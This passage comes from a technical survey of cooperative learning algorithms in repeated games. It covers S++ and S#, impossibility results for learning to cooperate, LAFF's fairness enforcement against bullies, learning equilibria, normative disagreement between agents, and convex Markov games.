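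In the longest games, Bully tied with S++ for the highest average payoff because many of its opponents learned to give way. Its lowest ranking was for worst-case results, probably because it does badly against opponents that also don't give way.

S++ is one of the algorithms that give way, and in Chicken it learned to yield to Bully. Bully always dares, and no other response earns as much against it, so S++'s aspiration level drops until it accepts the payoff from yielding. S++ can also bully, and whether it cooperates depends on whether its partner resists. Against a copy of itself, it first tried to bully and turned to fair strategies when that failed. Against one reinforcement learner, bullying succeeded and S++ kept the larger share.

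### Trials with people

Crandall and colleagues then paired S++ with people in four games of at least 50 rounds each. They counted a round as mutual cooperation if the players followed the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of their gains over their security values. S++ regularly cooperated with copies of itself, but S++ and people cooperated with each other in less than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people didn't cooperate consistently either.

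The researchers suspected that people needed to talk, so they created a version called S#, which can send and respond to messages from a fixed list. Before each round, it can propose a plan, make a threat or comment on what has happened. The messages come from the expert that S# is following, so they usually match what S# does next. S# also favors experts whose plans fit its partner's latest proposal.

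In the final study, 66 volunteers played Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game that rewards taking turns, without knowing whether their partner was a person or the program S#. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between people and between people and S#. S# sent more threats and hostile messages than people did, and people sent more praise. Participants still rated the two as equally intelligent and clear, and many couldn't tell which they were playing.

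Two copies of S# cooperated more than any pair that included a person. They rarely stopped cooperating once they had done so for two rounds in a row, and they generally kept their promises. Many people broke off successful cooperation, which nearly always lowered their own payoffs, and a sizable share broke promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have done almost as well as pairs of S# if the people had been as loyal and honest as S#.

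These results depend on communication. Without messages, S# is the same as S++, and *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* notes that S++ often fails to establish cooperation with people, though it does well with similar machines. The trials with people covered only five games, all with two players who could see each other's actions and knew the payoffs, which stayed the same from round to round. S# calculates its experts from those payoffs, but a real partner's preferences are rarely so clear.

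Hiding the partner's identity may have mattered too. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* describes an experiment in which people knew whether they were playing a person or a language model. They cooperated with a fair model about as often as with other people, but less often with a selfish model or one that always cooperated. Since participants changed partners every round, the experiment doesn't show how cooperation would develop over repeated rounds with the same partner.

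### Partners who never forgive

S++ performs well against a wide range of algorithms, but it has no guarantee against an arbitrary partner. Loftin and Oliehoek show that this isn't a weakness of any particular design. They begin with this game, where the learner chooses the row and the table shows its payoffs:

| | Left | Right | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| **Right** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

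The learner might have either of two partners. One plays Left until the learner plays Right, then plays Neutral forever. The other plays Right until the learner plays Left, then plays Neutral forever. Game theorists call these grim-trigger strategies.

With either partner, the learner could earn 2 a round if it knew what to do. But it must choose its first action before it has learned anything, and the wrong choice limits it to 1 a round from then on. If it plays Left first with probability q, it can average at most 1 + q with the partner who wants Left and 2 − q with the one who wants Right. The smaller of these is highest when q is 1/2, so the highest average it can guarantee is 3/2.

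Loftin and Oliehoek measure the loss by adaptive regret. Let V(s) be the learner's expected long-run average payoff if it follows strategy s from the start and the partner reacts to it. For a set E of alternative strategies,

adaptive regret = (the highest V(e) for any e in E) − V(the learner's own strategy)

In this example, the adaptive regret is 2 − 3/2 = 1/2 for each partner. Few cooperative partners would be this unforgiving, but a reasonable one might switch to a safe action if the learner's first moves surprised it.

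### Partners who take time to adapt

One response is to consider only partners who eventually forgive. A partner is flexible if the learner can test any strategy in E within a fixed time, whatever has happened before. Formally, each strategy e has a long-run value μ, and if the learner follows e for s rounds, the expected gap between its average payoff and μ is at most c/sʳ, where c and r are constants and r is greater than 1/4. Some existing algorithms have no adaptive regret with flexible partners. They try each strategy for longer and longer periods and increasingly favour the one that has earned the most.

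Many ordinary learners are not flexible, because their reactions depend on the whole history. Suppose the partner in the game above wants the same outcomes as the learner and uses fictitious play. The learner plays Left for 1,000 rounds and then tests Right for 500. The partner has still seen Left more often, so it continues to play Left, and the learner earns 0 throughout the test. If the learner had kept playing Right long enough, the partner would have switched and the learner would have earned 2 a round. After 10,000 rounds of Left, even a test of 5,000 rounds would give the same misleading result.

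Loftin and Oliehoek therefore propose a weaker condition. A partner is open-ended if the long-run average payoff of each strategy in E does not depend on the history of play. The learner can then always recover from its mistakes, but the condition does not limit how long recovery takes. In games where both players want the same outcomes, fictitious play is open-ended.

### The impossibility theorem

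This condition isn't enough. Loftin and Oliehoek's Theorem 4.7 says that for any N of at least 3, there is a game with N actions for each player where every learning algorithm has an open-ended partner that leaves it with an adaptive regret of at least

½[(N − 2)/N − δ]²

Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and δ can be as small as we like. Ignoring δ, the bound is about 0.06 for 3 actions, 0.32 for 10 and 0.48 for 100.

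The proof uses a game where the learner earns 1 if both players choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Each alternative strategy in E repeats one action. The partner's strategy depends on whether the learner eventually settles on an action.

Suppose first that there are 10 actions and the learner always settles on one. The partner plays at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. It then rewards one action by copying it whenever the learner has just played it, and otherwise keeps playing at random. The partner's designer knows the learner's algorithm and chooses to reward the action the learner is least likely to settle on. The learner settles on that action with probability at most 1/10, so it will probably earn 1/10 a round forever, when it could have earned 1 by repeating the rewarded action. Its adaptive regret is at least 0.8 − δ.

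Now suppose the learner never stops exploring. Each time it switches to a new action, the partner plays at random and starts to match the action only if the learner keeps playing it for slightly longer than it is likely to. If the learner tries one action for 10 rounds, another for 20 and another for 40, the partner would have started to match them after 11, 21 and 41. The learner would earn 1 a round if it committed to any action, but it always switches too soon and earns 1/10. If the learner switches at random times, the partner sets each wait so that the learner's chance of outlasting it halves with each new trial, and the total chance over the whole game is at most δ. The adaptive regret is therefore at least 0.9 − δ.

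A learner can also randomize whether it ever settles. Let γ be the probability that it explores forever against a partner who plays at random. With 10 actions and a tiny δ, the partner designed for learners that settle causes a regret of at least 0.8 − γ, and the partner designed for explorers causes at least 0.8γ (using 0.8 in place of 0.9 to simplify the algebra). The learner's best choice is to make these equal by setting γ to about 0.44, but it can then still suffer a regret of about 0.36. A simpler, slightly looser formula gives the bound of 0.32.

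To avoid penalizing the learner's early mistakes, Loftin and Oliehoek define a second measure that compares the learner only with what it could still earn after the worst possible start. The same bound still applies, because an open-ended partner already allows full recovery.

The theorem concerns lost opportunities, and a learner can still guarantee its security value. In this game, it can guarantee 1/N by choosing at random, and in the proof it earns about that much. The partner must be designed for a particular algorithm, so the theorem doesn't show that one partner can defeat every learner. If the partner shares the learner's payoffs, it also gives up most of its own. When chance determines whether a learner settles, there may be no computer program that can work out how long the partner should wait. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some learner could succeed with every open-ended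 partner that a computer can run.

### Assuming that partners are sensible

Since the partners in the proof behave so strangely, Loftin and Oliehoek suggest ruling them out by assuming that partners adapt for a reason. For instance, a partner might use a complicated strategy only if it expects to earn more than with a simple one. One could also limit how many steps ahead the partner reasons about what the learner thinks.

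Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2025), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate*, make two assumptions about a whole population. Each member must be consistent, meaning its external regret per round is small against any partner. Any two members must also be compatible, meaning both do nearly as well playing each other as they would in some efficient equilibrium of the stage game. The players don't know each other's payoffs.

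An outsider can still fail to cooperate with such a population. Its members might use their first few moves as a secret handshake to signal their preferences, and then play an agreed equilibrium. They switch to Hedge if a partner gets the handshake wrong or later causes them too much regret. The outsider can't guess the handshake, so Loftin and colleagues let it study records of members playing each other.

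Copying a member perfectly would take an enormous number of records, because the member's next move may depend on everything that has happened so far. Loftin and colleagues show that the outsider needs far fewer records if it imitates a member only until average play is close to an efficient equilibrium, then commits to its own part of that equilibrium. A consistent partner will either continue with its part or switch to something it likes at least as well.

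Both assumptions are necessary. Partners who are consistent but not compatible may settle into poor outcomes with each other, and the outsider won't learn how to do better from records of those games. Partners who are compatible but not consistent may punish a single mistake forever, so the outsider would have to imitate them perfectly.

The definition of success is also modest. Loftin and colleagues measure the outsider's altruistic regret, which is how far its partner's payoff falls below what the partner would earn in its least favourable efficient equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only equilibrium of a single round is mutual defection, so two agents that always defect have no altruistic regret. In Chicken, the partner's least favourable equilibrium is the one where the outsider always dares and the partner yields, so an outsider that bullies its partner into yielding has none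 either.

### Reacting in time

A learner has to notice exploitation before it can respond. In *Reactivity and safe learning in multi-agent systems* (2006), Banerjee and Peng find that simpler learners can exploit PHC-Exploiter, an algorithm designed to exploit them. They explain this by reactivity, which is roughly how quickly a learner responds to changes in the other learner's behaviour, and argue that nobody can design a learner that deliberately avoids exploitation.

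Their analysis covers only a few algorithms, but any learner that responds only to what it has observed faces a similar delay. If an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma waits for ten defections before it stops cooperating, a partner who defects ten times leaves it with a score 7.5 lower than mutual cooperation would have. If the agent instead responds to every defection, and a well-meaning partner defects by accident 5% of the time, the agent will retaliate by mistake about once every 20 rounds. Banerjee and Peng propose adjusting reactivity during the game to balance safety against sensitivity to noise. DiGiovanni and Tewari's algorithm, LAFF, aims to make exploitation unprofitable over the whole game while accepting some early losses.

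## Setting a fair share and making exploitation unprofitable

Guaranteeing an agent a minimum payoff gives its opponents no reason to play fairly. In Chicken, a bully earns 1 a round against an agent that always learns the best response, while a program that takes turns daring earns only 0.625.

To change this, the agent has to dare back sometimes, so that bullying gives a lower payoff than fair play. In Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' terms, it has to take the bully's favourite outcome off the agent's menu. LAFF ("Lead and Follow Fairly"), the algorithm in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, does this. As far as DiGiovanni and Tewari know, it is the first algorithm proven both to have low regret against several kinds of opponent and to protect against exploitation.

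### What counts as a fair payoff

LAFF's standard of fairness is the egalitarian bargaining solution, which maximizes the smaller of the players' gains over their security values. In Chicken, if the players reach (1, 0.25) in a fraction w of the rounds and (0.25, 1) in the rest, their gains are 0.75w and 0.75(1 − w). The smaller gain is largest at w = 1/2, which gives each player 0.625.

Chicken is symmetric, so most other standards of fairness also give 0.625 each. They differ in asymmetric games such as this one from Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. Two people want to go to a concert together, but they like different composers:

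| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The security values are 4/3 for the row player and 2/3 for the column player. If the players use a shared coin to choose Bach in a share w of the rounds, they earn 2 + 2w and 2 − w. These are the choices that four well-known standards recommend:

| Standard | Rule | Share of Bach | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
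| Egalitarian | Make the smaller gain as large as possible | 2/9 | 2.44, 1.78 |
| Nash | Maximize the product of the gains | 1/2 | 3, 1.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Give both players the same fraction of their largest possible gain | 1/2 | 3, 1.5 |
| Utilitarian | Maximize the total payoff | 1 | 4, 1 |

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions agree here because neither depends on the units of each player's payoffs. Halving the row player's payoffs turns the two concerts into (2, 1) and (1, 2), a symmetric game with an obvious even split. The egalitarian solution also splits the rounds evenly in that version, but in the original game it chooses Bach in only two rounds out of nine. The egalitarian solution therefore makes sense only if a point of payoff is worth the same to both players.

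The other solutions also have drawbacks. Under the Nash solution, a player can end up worse off when the available payoffs improve. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution can change when someone removes an outcome that neither player would have chosen.

People who agree on the egalitarian rule may still disagree about where to measure gains from. Stastny and colleagues measure them from the payoff of 0 that both players get if they fail to coordinate, rather than from the security values. The egalitarian choice is then Stravinsky every time, which gives each player 2.

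### When punishment is strong enough

An agent can only insist on a fair payoff if its opponent would lose by refusing. Let u be the opponent's average payoff under the proposed arrangement and s its security value. Let r be the most it could gain in a single round by departing from the arrangement, and K the number of past rounds that the players' strategies can take into account. The arrangement is enforceable with a margin of ε if

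K·u ≥ K·s + r + ε

The left side is what the opponent earns over K rounds by complying. The right side is its one-off gain from cheating, plus what it earns over K rounds while the agent holds it to its security value, plus the margin.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives u = 0.75, s = 0.25 and r = 0.25. With K = 1, the inequality holds for any margin up to 0.25, so one round of punishment is enough. The resulting agent cooperates by default and defects once after each defection by its opponent, which is tit-for-tat.

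In Chicken, no punishment is necessary. An opponent that dares when it should yield gets 0 instead of 0.25, and one that yields when it should dare gets 0.5 instead of 1. An opponent that departs from the arrangement therefore loses at least 0.25, so r is −0.25.

Other games need longer punishments. If the fair payoff is 0.30, the security value 0.25, the temptation 0.20 and the margin 0.01, the agent must be able to punish for five rounds. If the fair payoff is no higher than the security value, as in zero-sum games, no length of punishment lets the agent enforce the fair payoff when cheating brings any gain.

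The same threat can also support unfair demands. With K = 1 and a tiny margin, a leader in the Prisoner's Dilemma can demand an average of about 0.83 and leave its partner 0.50. With K = 10, it can demand about 0.91 and leave 0.275. DiGiovanni and Tewari use the term "Bully value" for the most that a leader can enforce, which is 1 in Chicken.

### Opponents and experts

LAFF prepares for three classes of opponent, each with its own benchmark for regret:

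- **Bounded Memory** opponents follow a fixed strategy that depends only on the last K rounds. The benchmark is the best long-run average that any strategy could earn against them.
- **Followers** learn the best response once the agent settles on a fixed strategy, provided that this response pays them at least their own fairness threshold. If the threshold is zero, the benchmark is the Bully value. If they insist on the egalitarian solution, the benchmark is the agent's payoff in that solution.
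- **Adversarial** opponents may do anything, and the benchmark is the security value.

The formal definition of Bounded Memory requires the opponent to play every action with positive probability in every situation. This rules out partners who never forgive. Strictly, it also rules out tit-for-tat and a bully that never yields, although DiGiovanni and Tewari use both as examples.

Like S++, LAFF chooses among experts, but it works through them in a fixed order, starting with the most ambitious. The table gives their targets in Chicken:

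| Stage | Expert | Target | Suitable opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conditional Follower | 1 | Fixed and very generous |
| 2 | Bully Leader | 1 | A follower that accepts any deal |
| 3 | Conditional Follower | 0.625 | Fixed and fair |
| 4 | Egalitarian Leader | 0.625 | A follower that insists on a fair deal |
| 5 | Conditional Follower | 0.25 | Fixed and less generous |
| 6 | Conditional Maximin | None | Adversarial |

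The Egalitarian Leader plays its part in the egalitarian solution and punishes departures from it for only as many rounds as enforcement requires. The Bully Leader does the same for the most selfish enforceable arrangement. The Conditional Follower uses Q-learning, a standard method of estimating from experience the long-run value of each action in each situation. Conditional Maximin plays the maximin strategy.

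LAFF runs each expert for a block of rounds and then calculates the average payoff since that expert took over. If the average falls short of the target by more than an allowance for learning and chance, LAFF moves to the next expert and never returns to an earlier stage. The allowance shrinks as the expert plays more rounds, so a persistent shortfall eventually triggers a switch.

The two conditional experts also test for exploitation within each block. The Conditional Follower checks whether its own average payoff has fallen too far below a fairness threshold set by the designer. Conditional Maximin checks whether the opponent is earning roughly its fair payoff or more. An expert whose test is positive starts playing like the Egalitarian Leader.

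### LAFF against a bully

Suppose LAFF plays Chicken with a fairness threshold of 0.625, and its opponent always dares. The Conditional Follower learns that yielding is the best response, but this earns only 0.25, so it starts playing like the Egalitarian Leader. It now dares in half the rounds, and its average payoff is still far below the first target of 1. LAFF tries the Bully Leader, which earns 0, and then returns to playing the egalitarian solution. If it reaches Conditional Maximin, it yields again until it detects that the opponent is earning 1, then resumes daring half the time.

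In the long run the bully earns 0.5 a round, less than the 0.625 it would have earned by taking turns. LAFF earns 0.125, half its security value. LAFF therefore earns less by resisting than it would by yielding, so resistance is worthwhile only as a deterrent that influences which programs other people deploy. Those people need to know in advance that LAFF will resist, or learn it in time to change their program.

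LAFF responds differently to tit-for-tat. In Chicken, tit-for-tat copies LAFF's last action, so LAFF can average 0.625 by alternating between daring and yielding. This meets the threshold, so LAFF follows.

LAFF bullies fictitious play. Fictitious play yields to an opponent that keeps daring, so the Bully Leader earns 1 a round. LAFF gives opponents a fair share only when they refuse to accept less.

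### What the theorem promises

DiGiovanni and Tewari define non-exploitability for Bounded Memory opponents. The definition covers opponents whose strategy holds the agent below its fairness threshold by more than a margin η and would earn them more than their fair payoff against maximin play. The agent is non-exploitable if every such opponent has linear regret relative to any payoff above its fair share, meaning that the opponent falls short of that payoff by at least some fixed amount per round. A bully may earn as much as it would by playing fair, but not noticeably more in the long run.

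The main theorem says that, with high probability, LAFF's regret against suitable members of all three classes grows no faster than

(S·A·log(T²/δ))^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

multiplied by a constant. Here T is the number of rounds, S the number of situations that the learner distinguishes, A the number of its actions and δ a small probability of error. The regret per round shrinks to zero, but a game has to be eight times as long to halve it. The theorem also says that LAFF is non-exploitable with high probability in any game where the egalitarian solution is enforceable.

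The proof first shows that an opponent can't beat its fair payoff for long against the Egalitarian Leader, because the punishment for each departure outweighs the gain. It then shows that the exploitation tests rarely raise false alarms and usually catch an exploiter within half a block. Finally, it shows that LAFF doesn't get stuck with the wrong expert. If LAFF keeps an expert whose target is above the benchmark for its opponent, it must already be earning about that much. If LAFF reaches the expert designed for its opponent, the payoffs are high enough to pass the switching test.

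The theorem leaves out many opponents. Its regret bound excludes fixed opponents that hold LAFF below its threshold, because LAFF gives up payoff to punish them. It covers followers only if they accept any deal or insist on exactly the egalitarian solution, so it excludes a follower that would accept 0.4 in Chicken.

LAFF guarantees its security value only against a severely restricted class of adversaries. Against maximin play, the opponent must earn less than its fair payoff, by a further margin, over every stretch of at least T^(1/4) rounds, or about 21 in a game of 200,000. In Chicken, an opponent that dares in more than a quarter of the rounds in such a stretch would earn too much. LAFF gives up the guarantee against many ordinary opponents in order to deter bullies.

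The bounds are also weak in games of realistic length. With two actions and one round of memory, LAFF's setup has 64 distinct situations. If the unstated constant were 1 and δ were 0.05, the formula would allow a regret of about 0.26 per round after 200,000 rounds, which is most of the 0.375 gap between the fair payoff and the security value.

### The tournament

DiGiovanni and Tewari tested LAFF in 11 games from six families, with 50 trials of 200,000 rounds for each pairing. They set the fairness threshold at the enforceable egalitarian payoff and adjusted the switching test on four other games.

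In most of the games, LAFF's total regret eventually levelled off. A bully playing against LAFF had linear regret, as the theory predicts. This comparison leaves out four games in which the Bully and egalitarian solutions are the same, so there is nothing to exploit. In one game, Manipulator appeared to be trying to exploit LAFF, which punished it and gave up some of its own payoff.

In three games, LAFF had linear regret against Q-learning and a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, neither of which was exploiting it. DiGiovanni and Tewari suggest that the switching tests are hard to set because they depend on quantities the designer doesn't know, and that longer games may be necessary.

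They then averaged the payoffs for every pair of eight algorithms. The next table shows what each algorithm earned against whichever of the eight did best against it. This is the payoff to expect if the other side knows which algorithm it will face and chooses accordingly. Some games are asymmetric, so there are separate results for player 1 and player 2:

| Algorithm | As player 1 | As player 2 |
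|---|---|---|
| Bully | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| LAFF | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| S++ | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Q-learning | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Fictitious play | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Manipulator | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| M-Qubed (a reinforcement learner) | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Forgiving tit-for-tat | 0.61 | 0.67 |

Bully comes first because the best response to it is an algorithm that gives way, and LAFF comes second because the best response to LAFF is LAFF itself.

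DiGiovanni and Tewari also simulated a population in which algorithms spread in proportion to their success. Over 1,000 runs, LAFF on average took over the whole population. It had no clear lead at the start, since LAFF and Manipulator both earn about 0.72 in their weaker role when averaged over all eight opponents. LAFF gains an advantage as it becomes more common, because no other algorithm does as well against LAFF as LAFF itself does.

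In the simulation, each algorithm's score was the lower of its average payoffs as player 1 and player 2. DiGiovanni and Tewari argue that users may want an algorithm that does well in both roles because they don't know in advance which one they will have. Their argument is reasonable, but this score also favours algorithms that share gains equally, as LAFF does with its copies.

### Learning equilibrium

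People who choose algorithms for their agents are playing a game in which each move is an algorithm. Brafman and Tennenholtz (2004), in *Efficient learning equilibrium*, proposed that the learning algorithms should be in equilibrium, so that nobody gains by switching to another one. They also required the algorithms to reach the desired payoff within a reasonable number of rounds. Such algorithms exist for repeated games in which the players observe everything relevant, but the paper shows that they don't always exist when observation is imperfect.

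Tennenholtz (2012), in *Robust Learning Equilibrium*, points out that two algorithms may converge to an equilibrium of the game even though one player could have done better with a different algorithm. *Rationality of Learning Algorithms in Repeated Normal-Form Games* (2024) proves that a player can gain by an arbitrarily large factor by abandoning fictitious play. The paper removes this incentive by adding a punishment phase, which begins when an agent detects that the other has stopped following the algorithm.

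The tournament results show both a fair and an unfair learning equilibrium. These are the average payoffs for three of the algorithms, with player 1 choosing the row:

| | Bully | Q-learning | LAFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bully** | 0.48, 0.44 | 0.91, 0.63 | 0.61, 0.49 |
| **Q-learning** | 0.68, 0.85 | 0.83, 0.74 | 0.71, 0.84 |
| **LAFF** | 0.55, 0.61 | 0.90, 0.66 | 0.77, 0.74 |

If both users choose LAFF, neither gains by switching. But Bully paired with Q-learning is also an equilibrium. Bully does best against Q-learning because Q-learning gives way, and a user facing Bully does best with Q-learning because giving way earns more than resisting. As player 2 against Bully, Q-learning earns 0.63, while LAFF would earn 0.49.

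If both users try to be the bully, they earn only 0.48 and 0.44. DiGiovanni and Tewari argue that it may be easier to coordinate on LAFF, because the users don't have to agree on who leads and who follows.

The table supports them in another way. Against Q-learning, LAFF earns only 0.01 less than Bully in either role, whereas against LAFF, Bully earns 0.13 to 0.16 less than LAFF. If roughly one in ten Q-learning opponents used LAFF instead, LAFF would be a better choice than Bully. But LAFF's equilibrium also holds by only a small margin, because M-Qubed earns 0.76 against LAFF as player 1, just 0.01 less than LAFF does.

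These equilibria are also based on average payoffs over 11 games, with only eight algorithms to choose from. Tennenholtz's definition is much stricter, because it requires that nobody can gain by switching to any other algorithm in any game of the class.

The same pressures affect pricing algorithms. In *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026), users choose a trained pricing strategy and how quickly it should keep learning. One strategy reached about 65% on the paper's collusion scale against a copy of itself, but it was a poor choice because most other trained strategies could easily exploit it. When agents began with pessimistic beliefs about a rival's willingness to collude, the equilibrium shifted towards strategies that did well from the start without further learning. Customers benefit if this collusion fails, as with Hartline's sellers.

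### When fairness standards differ

LAFF's equilibrium with itself depends on both copies using the same standard of fairness. Stastny and colleagues ask what happens when two companies train their agents separately and give them different but reasonable standards, which they call normative disagreement.

In the concert game, suppose one agent wants to maximize the total payoff and always chooses Bach, while the other wants equal payoffs and always chooses Stravinsky. Both earn 0, which is below their security values. Neither is trying to exploit the other, and both would have earned more by going to either concert together.

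Stastny and colleagues tested this with two learning methods. One, LOLA, accounts for how the agent's own learning affects its partner's learning. The other is a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), from *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017). An amTFT agent learns one strategy for cooperating and another for punishing, and switches to punishing when its partner defects. In the original experiments, it resisted defectors and taught learning partners to cooperate.

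The researchers let amTFT agents pursue different standards of fairness and paired agents that had trained separately. The Prisoner's Dilemma and a game where players collect coins on a grid each have one obvious way to cooperate, and in both games these pairs usually cooperated. In the repeated concert game and an asymmetric version of the coin game, pairs that shared a standard did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs with different standards did much worse.

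In the asymmetric coin game, two agents can collect a cooperation coin only by stepping on it together. Always doing this produces the highest total payoff, but one agent benefits more than the other. A standard that penalizes inequality would let the disadvantaged agent sometimes take a coin that only it can collect. An amTFT agent designed to maximize the total payoff treats this as defection and punishes it.

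### Flexible agents and stubborn partners

Stastny and colleagues' remedy is to give each agent a set of acceptable standards. If the agent detects that its partner is following a different standard, it picks again at random from its own set. It punishes only behaviour that a different standard can't explain. The agents can cooperate if their sets share at least one standard.

The table gives the scores in the asymmetric coin game. A score of 1 means that the outcome was optimal under at least one of the two standards, and 0 means that cooperation failed completely:

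| Player 1's standard | Player 2: total payoff | Player 2: less inequality | Player 2: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Total payoff** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

One kind of disagreement lowered the score to 0.12, while the other did little harm, with a score of 0.92. This is probably because the agents in the first case each insisted on the standard that favoured them, while those in the second each followed the standard that favoured the other. In the first case, making player 2 flexible raised the score to 0.69, and making player 1 flexible raised it to 0.91.

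But a flexible agent ends up following the standard of a stubborn partner. Suppose that the users in the concert game can make their agents either insist on their favourite concert or accept both. If two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on either concert, and we ignore the time they take to do so, the average payoffs are:

| | Insist | Accept either |
|---|---|---|
| **Insist** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
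| **Accept either** | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

This is another game of Chicken, in which each user does best by insisting if the other is flexible and being flexible if the other insists. The remedy prevents many accidental conflicts, but it also gives users a reason to make their agents stubborn.

Stastny and colleagues argue that this trade-off is fundamental. Suppose the column player's strategy is part of an equilibrium in which both choose Stravinsky and earn 2. If the row player could earn more than 2 against that strategy by insisting, it would do so, and the arrangement would no longer be an equilibrium. The column player can therefore be more accommodating only by becoming exploitable. This limit would remain even if the agents could talk to each other.

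LAFF's fairness threshold involves the same choice. Suppose the row player in the concert game demands its Nash payoff of 3, while the column player demands its egalitarian payoff of 1.78. No arrangement satisfies both, because giving the column player 1.78 leaves at most 2.44 for the row player. Each would see the other as an exploiter. If both accepted 10% less than they demanded, they could agree to choose Bach in 35% to 40% of the rounds. However, an opponent who knew about this tolerance could hold the row player to 2.7.

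DiGiovanni and Tewari acknowledge that a fixed threshold may prevent cooperation with agents that follow other sensible standards. They also note that LAFF sometimes punishes partners that keep its payoff below the threshold but don't profit from doing so, even though LAFF has no strategic reason to punish them.

In symmetric games, an equal share is the obvious standard of fairness, but it may still be hard to obtain. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) studies symmetric games with several players and finds that no learner can guarantee an equal share if its opponents can change their strategies arbitrarily fast. A learner can get close if there is a limit on how much its opponents' behaviour changes over the game. To halve the possible shortfall, the change per round must fall to about an eighth of its previous level.

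### Learning what is fair

LAFF and the agents of Stastny and colleagues need to know both players' payoffs. *Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2019) shows how two copies of an algorithm can learn the egalitarian solution without knowing these in advance. After each round, both players see both actions and both payoffs, which vary randomly around unknown averages. A later version of the paper, *A novel individually rational objective in multi-agent multi-armed bandits* (2020), names the algorithm UCRG.

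The algorithm estimates the average payoffs of each pair of actions, with a margin of error that shrinks as the players try that pair more often. It then assumes the highest payoffs within those margins and computes the egalitarian solution. The solution never needs more than two pairs of actions, so the algorithm can find it by checking every combination. The players follow this solution until they have used some pair of actions twice as often as before, then recalculate. If the estimates are too uncertain to identify the fair outcome, the players try the actions responsible for the uncertainty.

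The solution isn't always mutual cooperation. Tossou and colleagues describe a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 0.8 from mutual cooperation. If only one player defects, the payoffs are (1.8, 0) or (0.1, 1.8), depending on who defects. By mixing these two outcomes, both players can average about 0.93.

Small errors in estimating payoffs can greatly change the egalitarian solution. Suppose that every outcome gives the first player 0.5, and one of them gives the second player 1. The egalitarian solution gives the second player 1, since this doesn't reduce the first player's payoff. But if another outcome gives both players slightly more than 0.5, the solution may switch to that outcome, and the second player would lose almost half its payoff. To detect a difference of ε, the players need about 1/ε² trials. Tossou and colleagues use games like this to prove that every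 algorithm's worst-case regret relative to the egalitarian payoff is at least of order T^(2/3). Their algorithm achieves this rate up to a logarithmic factor.

The proven bound is too loose to be useful in short games. When each player has two actions, its main term allows a loss of about 0.75 per round after 200,000 rounds, and about 0.05 after a billion.

Tossou and colleagues' algorithm also needs information about whether it is playing a copy of itself. Against any other opponent, it aims only for the security value, with a total shortfall that grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. It therefore doesn't deter bullies, and DiGiovanni and Tewari point out that it can't provably cooperate with any agent except a copy of itself.

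## Writing fairness and safety into long-run objectives

LAFF enforces fairness by reacting to what its opponent does. A designer can instead write a fairness or safety requirement into the agent's objective, so the agent learns to meet it while maximizing its payoff. This suits requirements about a whole pattern of behaviour, such as visiting two places equally often or using a risky action in fewer than a tenth of steps.

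### Why a reward for each step is not enough

Reinforcement learning normally gives an agent a reward at each step, and the agent maximizes the total. Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between two routes, and the designer wants it to use each one half the time. If the routes earn a and b, and the agent takes the first with frequency f, its average reward is fa + (1 − f)b. This is linear in f, so it is highest at f = 0 or f = 1, unless a and b are equal, in which case every f does equally well. So no choice of a and b makes f = 1/2 the only best answer.

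Subtracting a penalty of (f − 1/2)² solves the problem, but this penalty depends on the agent's behaviour over the whole run, so the designer can't divide it into fixed amounts for each step. Rewards could depend on a record of past choices, but then the agent would have many more situations to learn about.

### Convex Markov games

*Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt and colleagues, 2025) gives a general model for objectives of this kind. The model extends the Markov game, in which the players' actions determine both their rewards and the probability of moving to each possible next state. A repeated game whose players remember one round is a Markov game in which the state is the last pair of actions.

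An agent's occupancy measure is the long-run discounted frequency with which it takes each action in each state:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · P(the state is s and the agent takes action a at step t)

The discount factor γ is below 1, so earlier steps count for more, and the factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. An agent's payoff in an ordinary Markov game is a weighted sum of these frequencies, while a convex Markov game allows any continuous function that is concave in the agent's own occupancy measure. Averaging two occupancy measures therefore gives a payoff at least as high as the average of their two payoffs. The penalty for unequal routes fits this definition, as do bonuses for varied behaviour and penalties for departing from human behaviour. The game is called convex because the corresponding loss is convex.

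When the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces a convex problem. Its possible occupancy measures are the solutions of linear equations that balance the flow into and out of each state. These solutions form a convex set, and every local maximum of a concave function on such a set is also a global maximum, so standard methods can find the agent's best response.

The joint problem isn't convex. Suppose two agents start in a room and leave for good only if both choose to go in the same step, with γ = 0.9. If both always go, they spend 10% of the discounted time in the room, and if neither ever goes, they spend all of it there. Halfway between these outcomes, they would spend 55% of the discounted time in the room, and each would choose to go in one of every 11 steps there. To leave that soon, they would have to go together in one step out of 11, but agents that each go at that rate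 independently do so only once in 121 steps, so they can't reach the halfway point. If one agent always goes, the other can reach the point halfway between always going and never going by choosing to go in one step out of 11.

### Finding an equilibrium

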